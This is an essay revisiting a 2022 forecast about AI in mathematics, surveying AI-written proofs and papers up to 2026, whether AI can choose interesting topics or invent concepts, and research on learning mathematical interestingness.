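Language models can also write the text of a paper. In May 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions by Mel Nathanson about sums of integers. One concerned how many different sums you can get by adding two members of a set of k integers, where a member can be added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives 5 sums and {0, 1, 3} gives 6. Nathanson had shown that integers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to get every possible count, and asked whether a smaller range would do. ChatGPT took 17 minutes to find a construction whose range grows only like k², the best possible rate.

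ChatGPT then improved a result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, about sums of k members, for any fixed k. It replaced a bound that was exponential in k with one that grew like a fixed power of k, and wrote the argument up as a preprint. Rajagopal thought it almost certainly correct and would have been proud to find its main idea after a week or two. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, said he had contributed no mathematics and that the result would definitely have been publishable if a person had produced it. But he saw no point in sending it to a journal, because anyone could read it online and nobody needed the credit. This is close to the proof forecast, except that nobody tried to publish the result in a journal.

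### Has an AI chosen the topic of a published paper?

Read literally, the topic forecast may have come true before the post was written. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that compared numerical properties of graphs (networks of points joined by lines) and conjectured inequalities between them. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points no two of which are joined. Fan Chung proved it in the *Journal of Graph Theory* in 1988. Although the program suggested the theorem, Fajtlowicz had chosen the general subject and the properties to compare.

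A later program, Simon Colton's HR, fits the topic forecast better. It proposed studying whole numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors, such as 8, which has four divisors. Colton published a paper on these numbers in the *Journal of Integer Sequences* in 1999, including conjectures generated by HR. Other mathematicians had already defined the numbers, but that forecast, unlike the whole-paper one, does not require originality.

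The author was probably thinking of systems more like ChatGPT. The closest known example from such systems is a discovery by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write programs and gradually improve them. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used it to search for large values of the d-invariant, which measures the complexity of certain networks of permutations. When the number of objects being permuted was a power of 2, AlphaEvolve's program became very short, and the mathematicians realized that the networks it was finding were high-dimensional cubes. They had not asked for cubes or known that such large ones were there. But people had chosen the area and recognized the pattern, and Quanta Magazine mentions only a preprint, from January 2026.

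Faster progress by AI in proving theorems could make papers of this kind rarer, because the topic forecast requires mainly human proofs. A paper doesn't count if the AI also proves what it suggested. Humans and AI already divide the work less clearly than the forecast assumes. When Ravi Vakil and colleagues used Google models on a problem in algebraic geometry, they saw from a model's proof of a simple case how a general argument might work. They sketched that argument, and the model filled in the details.

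### Why the wholly AI-written paper is still missing

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, sorted into 372 groups, after giving a model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but the model was solving problems it had been given. OpenAI put the papers on the code-sharing site GitHub instead of sending them to journals, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

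AxiomProver had somewhat more freedom in a project on the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. According to Axiom Math's *Selected publications*, AxiomProver was asked to formalize and improve Mazur's work, and it developed a refinement that gives an explicit lower bound for that proportion. The AI worked out what to prove, but people had chosen the topic, and the paper has a human author.

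Publishing norms are a further obstacle. In September 2026 an advisory group on mathematics and AI issued *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, based partly on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It recommends journals for papers that a mathematician fully understands and takes responsibility for, and public repositories for results that nobody yet understands. A wholly AI-written paper could still reach a journal if someone did this, but many would go to a repository however good they were.

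Some mathematicians object to the releases themselves. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not of scholarship. A month later, a set theorist wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) that most of the colleagues he had talked to were in no rush to read the papers. *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* predicted that a journal paper written wholly by AI would bring serious changes to mathematics, but such changes have begun without one.

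### What did other forecasters expect?

The author was not unusually pessimistic. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would routinely come up with and prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. The median answer was about 43 years, or around 2059. That milestone resembles the whole-paper forecast, except that the results need only be good enough to publish, not actually published.

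In early 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast how soon an AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that one would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to a similar milestone. Two systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though both had thought the event unlikely.

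Experts were still too cautious three years later. In 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt offered 3-to-1 odds against AI being able, by 2030, to write papers on its own that are as good as the best of 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose. Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that same month that the technology is very likely "bigger than the computer".

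### Lessons for forecasting

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how much the wording matters. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Assuming that nothing relevant changes before the deadline, and treating "under 1%" as 1%, the author's score is about 0.16 if the older programs and the AxiomProver papers count. If neither counts, it is about 0.33, worse than answering 50% to everything. Three related events are too few to show whether someone is a good forecaster.

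The reasoning behind the numbers is easier to judge. The author assumed that models would soon overcome their visible weakness at arithmetic, and that assumption held up well. They did not assume the same about logical errors, and expected models to suggest publishable ideas well before they could prove theorems. That matched what ChatGPT could do in 2022, but poorly predicted what would improve fastest. Training could reward checkable answers and proofs, but nobody has a comparable test for a good research topic. This could be seen at the time, since gjm had already proposed combining a language model with a proof checker.

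Requiring publication in a journal made the forecasts harder to meet. Peer review in mathematics can take a year or more, although Axiom reported five acceptances by late May 2026, less than four months after its first AxiomProver papers appeared. The larger problem is that a publishable AI result may never go to a journal, because nobody understands it well enough or has anything to gain from submitting it. In 2022, Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with one version of the Olympiad challenge, which required developers to make their AI public before the contest. He instead forecast whether the ability would exist.

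Tests can measure the ability to prove theorems more directly. In June 2026 a project called First Proof published the results of a test in which four AI systems attempted ten new research problems. According to Aarhus University, about thirty expert referees graded the answers much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written them. But people had chosen the problems, so the test could not show whether an AI would choose ones worth solving.

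## Would a machine choose mathematics that people find interesting?

The second half of *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* asks what mathematics a machine would work on if people left the choice to it. It defines mathematics as the study of statements in a formal system that are "true and interesting", and says that no software of 2022 could produce statements that were both. Theorem provers produced true statements, but they worked so close to the axioms that interesting ones were hard to get. Conversational models like ChatGPT produced statements that sounded interesting but often weren't true. Calculators and computer algebra systems did huge computations without thinking.

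The author then imagined joining all three. The combined machine gets a supercomputer, every university library and an instruction to produce truth and beauty, and mathematicians wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. After some months it publishes thousands of pages on the "spectralization" of "quasitowers". As far as experts can tell, the theorems are correct. But they concern objects the machine made up, and the pages include no problem that people have worked on.

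Other copies of the machine write papers about the first one's objects, then about each other's. Eventually they might replace ZFC with their own axioms, and then nobody could state their theorems in ordinary set theory.

### What is mathematical alignment?

The author uses the term "mathematical alignment" for the problem of making sure that a machine produces results people would find important and interesting, even if they give it only a vague instruction such as "produce true and beautiful math".

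The author thought this question was unsolved because nobody can say exactly what makes a statement interesting. Nothing in ZFC distinguishes the Riemann hypothesis from a random true string of symbols. Difficulty doesn't distinguish it either, because countless dull truths are just as far from the axioms. Practical use doesn't explain it, because most pure mathematics will probably never have any. The author suspected a mixture of fashion, social status and a liking for problems that are easy to understand but hard to solve.

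A machine's interests would depend on whatever its training rewarded. It might spend months on a random string and ignore the Riemann hypothesis, even if it found the hypothesis very hard. The author considered ethical alignment much more important, but thought mathematics might be a simpler setting to study alignment.

### Can people just throw away the boring results?

Gwern, the commenter who had criticized the choice of ChatGPT, thought mathematical alignment was about as hard as getting an image generator to draw what you want. If a model proves something dull, you can delete it and try again, losing only some electricity. An autonomous agent, by contrast, can do damage before anyone rejects what it has done. Developers could also reward useful work and penalize tangents. Gwern didn't mind if a model built strange new theories, as long as they shortened the proofs of theorems that people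 care about.

Another commenter guessed that interesting statements are those that are easy to understand and hard to prove. A statement that is hard to understand could still become interesting if it answered many simpler questions.

The author largely agreed but thought such ideas would be hard to use in training, and gave Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. Fermat wrote it down in the seventeenth century, and in 1994 Andrew Wiles completed a proof that relies on several layers of theory developed after Fermat.

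One of the lower layers, according to the author, is primary decomposition, which extends the factorization of whole numbers to ideals. In the integers, 12 = 4 × 3 becomes the statement that (12), the set of multiples of 12, consists of the numbers in both (4) and (3). The idea grew partly out of failed attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Emanuel Lasker proved an early version in 1905, but for almost 90 years nobody could have shown that it shortened the path to a proof of Fermat's theorem.

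Suppose a trainer in Fermat's time is watching two machines. One starts writing about primary decomposition and the other about quasitowers, and neither gets visibly closer to Fermat's equation. The trainer has to decide which to reward, probably after only a few lines. The author added that a persuasive mathematician who needed a grant could make either topic sound essential.

Gwern admitted that this wasn't easy but thought researchers had plenty of ideas for how to do it. For example, they could give many slightly different copies of a model some random axioms, a distant target theorem and a fixed amount of time, and keep only the copies that reached the target. After many rounds, the surviving models should favor steps that turn out to be useful later.

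That would spare the trainer from judging each step, but it isn't clear that a taste developed on problems with quick answers would work for a theory that takes 90 years to prove useful. Gwern's point about safety is stronger, since an unwanted theorem does no harm by itself. But it uses people's time as well as electricity, because someone has to read a result before rejecting it. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, complains that AI can already write papers much faster than mathematicians can check and understand them.

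### How interesting are n-cohesive ideals?

The n-cohesive ideal, a concept ChatGPT invented, is a useful test case. The author thought classifying the n-cohesive ideals of the integers would be "not completely trivial", and that it might be very difficult in other number rings. No one attempts a classification in the post or its comments, but the one for the integers takes only a few lines.

Let vₚ(m) be the number of times that a prime p divides m, so that v₃(18) = 2. For m above 1, Euler's formula gives the number of units in Z/m as a product of terms qᵏ⁻¹ × (q − 1), one for each prime power qᵏ in the factorization of m. If p divides m, factors of p can come from two places in this product. The power of p in m supplies vₚ(m) − 1 of them, and each q − 1 supplies vₚ(q − 1). So (m) is n-cohesive exactly when, for every prime p dividing m,

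vₚ(m) − 1 + (the sum of vₚ(q − 1) over all primes q dividing m) ≥ n.

For a prime power pᵏ, the sum is 0, which gives the earlier rule that k must be at least n + 1. For m = 18, the totals are 0 + 1 = 1 for the prime 2 and 1 + 0 = 1 for the prime 3, so (18) is 1-cohesive but not 2-cohesive.

The same condition makes it possible to list all the n-cohesive ideals. Choosing a set of primes fixes the sums, which determine the smallest exponent each prime needs. Any larger exponent also works. In the 5-cohesive case that the author had doubts about, 2 needs an exponent of at least 5 and 3 needs at least 6, so the smallest example with just those primes is 2⁵ × 3⁶ = 23,328. The other primes in a set don't lower the exponent that the largest one needs, so that exponent must be at least n + 1.

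A similar count works in the rings of integers that number theorists study, such as the Gaussian integers, which have the form a + bi. Dividing by 9 there gives 81 possible remainders, of which 72 are units. Since 72 = 2³ × 3², the ideal (9) is 2-cohesive, whereas in Z it is only 1-cohesive. The hard part in a general ring is finding how ordinary primes factor, which number theorists already study for other reasons.

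The definition is therefore sound and has plenty of examples, but the problem meant to show that it is interesting is closer to a homework exercise than a research project. A concept with a simple classification can still matter if other results depend on it, but no known theorem requires n-cohesive ideals. The commenter gjm had already thought the concept was unlikely to be worth studying.

### The 2025 argument about original concepts

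n-cohesive rings came up again on LessWrong in August 2025. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes there about AI and creativity, was explaining how he answers people who ask for the least impressive thing that AI won't be able to do by some future year. One of his answers was to make lots of original, interesting mathematical concepts. Some people objected that this is one of the most impressive things anyone can do. Benson-Tilsen chose it partly because failure would be easy to see. Mathematicians are supposed to turn vague ways of thinking into explicit definitions, so others can look at the definitions and judge them.

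A commenter offered n-cohesive rings as a counterexample, but added that the concept was almost three years old and was probably a fluke if there was still no better example. Someone else replied that newer models should produce flukes this good more often, and was then asked why, in that case, there was no better example from the previous year.

The lack of examples is only weak evidence, because most people were asking models to solve problems, not to invent definitions. But n-cohesive rings were also a weak counterexample, because the main question about them is easy to answer.

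Another commenter objected that "interesting" is too personal to be a useful standard, and that people would raise the bar as models improved. When a reader later asked whether AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős had changed his mind, Benson-Tilsen described a standard that was easier to check. He would be surprised if mathematicians started taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and using them in further theory, but proving something new was not enough.

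### Do recent AI proofs contain new concepts?

Some AI proofs from 2026 contain ideas that specialists admire. One is the proof of a result about sums of integers that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found for Gowers. Isaac Rajagopal's original argument used powers such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, because their sums coincide in a controlled way. For example, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16. But powers grow very quickly. ChatGPT started from much smaller numbers whose sums almost never coincide, and included both u and 4u for each number u. This kept the coincidence u + u + u + u = 4u without the rapid growth. Rajagopal had never seen the idea before and called it "original and clever".

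Mathematicians have praised other results in similar terms:

- Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought the unit distance proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas", as Physics World reports. The quotation comes from OpenAI's own announcement, but Quanta Magazine also called the result innovative.
- In August, Claude made progress on the zeros of the function at the center of the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.
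- An amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. ChatGPT used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question.

The last example comes closest to what Benson-Tilsen had in mind. Terence Tao said it had revealed "a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy", and he and Jared Duker Lichtman already saw other uses for the idea. But they first had to extract it from a badly written proof, and Tao thought it was too early to judge the idea's long-term importance.

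Other results needed no new concepts. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of its consequences. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts. After studying the AI proof, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

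Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, argues that even the best of these proofs do not show that AI can invent concepts. He compares Niels Henrik Abel's proof that no general formula using roots can solve polynomial equations of degree five or higher with Évariste Galois's later work. Galois studied the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain which equations such formulas can solve, and his concepts transformed algebra. Klainerman argues that AI has an advantage on existing problems because people have already posed them and developed most of the concepts needed to solve them.

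David Bessis, another mathematician, describes a similar division of labor in *The fall of the theorem economy*. One of his theorems was straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

This is a good reason not to treat a difficult proof as evidence that an AI has invented a concept, but a weaker reason to think AI never will. Plus reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in his prize lecture that AI would propose conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. In August, even Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

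The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain new concepts that nobody has found yet. Almost nobody can read it, and its written version is about 60,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge admitted his earlier figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

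### Can a program learn what is interesting?

Concept invention is hard to test directly. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), from the project that tested AI systems on unpublished research problems, says there are no concrete proposals yet for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Researchers have instead tested whether programs can rediscover old concepts, and whether models agree with people about which problems are interesting.

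*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, a system that forms new concepts from old ones by fixed rules. For example, adding "for some z" to "y = x × z" gives "x divides y". The number of possible concepts grows very quickly, so FERMAT needs a way to choose which ones to develop. The researchers had a language model write short programs that scored how interesting concepts were, then repeatedly improve the best programs. A program did well if it led FERMAT to some of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook.

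Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT found an average of 4.4 textbook items when it chose its steps at random and 8.6 when it favored concepts that took few steps to build. With the best learned programs, it found about 24, including powers and prime numbers. This lends some support to Gwern's view that rewards can steer a machine toward mathematics that people value. But the reward depended on a list of concepts that people already valued, so it couldn't be used to identify an important new one. Even the best programs overrated the concept of equality, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements.

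Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, tried to avoid scoring interest directly. Their system proposes conjectures from data, tries to prove them, and uses the results to decide what to do next. They tested it on the history of a conjecture Leonhard Euler made in 1758, that every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame, with a hole through it, gives 0. Mathematicians eventually explained the difference with homology, which uses algebra to count holes.

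Given data on surfaces and some linear algebra, the system recovered the central idea of homology. Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and concluded that the interaction between conjecturing and proving mattered most. The result is encouraging for the author's Fermat problem, because the system didn't need a trainer to judge how interesting each step was. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and described the surfaces with matrices that already suit the modern definition of homology.

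In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with college-level mathematics and 12 language models to rate competition problems and variants of them for interest and difficulty. The models' average interest ratings were fairly close to people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group.

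But the models seemed to have different reasons from people. Reasoning models gave nearly the same ratings for interest as for difficulty. The match between the two scored at least 0.9, compared with an average of 0.47 for people. Most models also did not match the variety of reasons that International Mathematical Olympiad contestants gave for finding problems interesting. None of this involved research mathematicians or research problems, so it is little evidence of whether a model could choose a good research topic.

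### Have AI systems drifted into private mathematics?

The leading systems have so far worked mainly on problems that people set them, including the two that mathematicians were waiting for in the author's story. Even when Claude changed direction, in the work that Maynard praised, it moved to a question that mathematicians already cared about. It had started with the full Riemann hypothesis and failed. According to TechSpot, it then worked on what share of the zeros can be proved to lie on the line where the hypothesis puts them all. It improved on the previous best figure of 41.6% after trying 650 ideas that didn't work.

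Part of the story has come true in a different form. Machines now produce correct proofs that are too long for people to read, but the theorems are ones that people wanted. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs still fail to give people insight, which is an important purpose of a proof. A machine can therefore choose the right problem and still leave mathematicians without much of what they find interesting about it.

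This record supports Gwern's view that people can direct these systems. It doesn't show what a system would do without direction, because people chose the problems, wrote the papers that the models learned from, and designed the rewards. Companies also have little reason to publish thousands of pages about quasitowers, so the public record would probably look much the same even if some models did pursue mathematics that people find uninteresting.

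*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) compares an undirected system to an unmanned probe on a new planet, and raises the question of how it would identify what is worth reporting back. A direct test would be to give a capable model months of computing time without assigning it a problem, then ask mathematicians whether the results interest them. None of the experiments above did this.

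People in Mishra and colleagues' study found many of the problems written by language models interesting, with average ratings of about 60 out of 100. But the models that best matched human taste on human-written problems were no better than the others at predicting these ratings, and the best predictor's correlation with them was only 0.34. This is a concern because an undirected system would have to judge mostly machine-made mathematics, and its later choices would build on those judgments.
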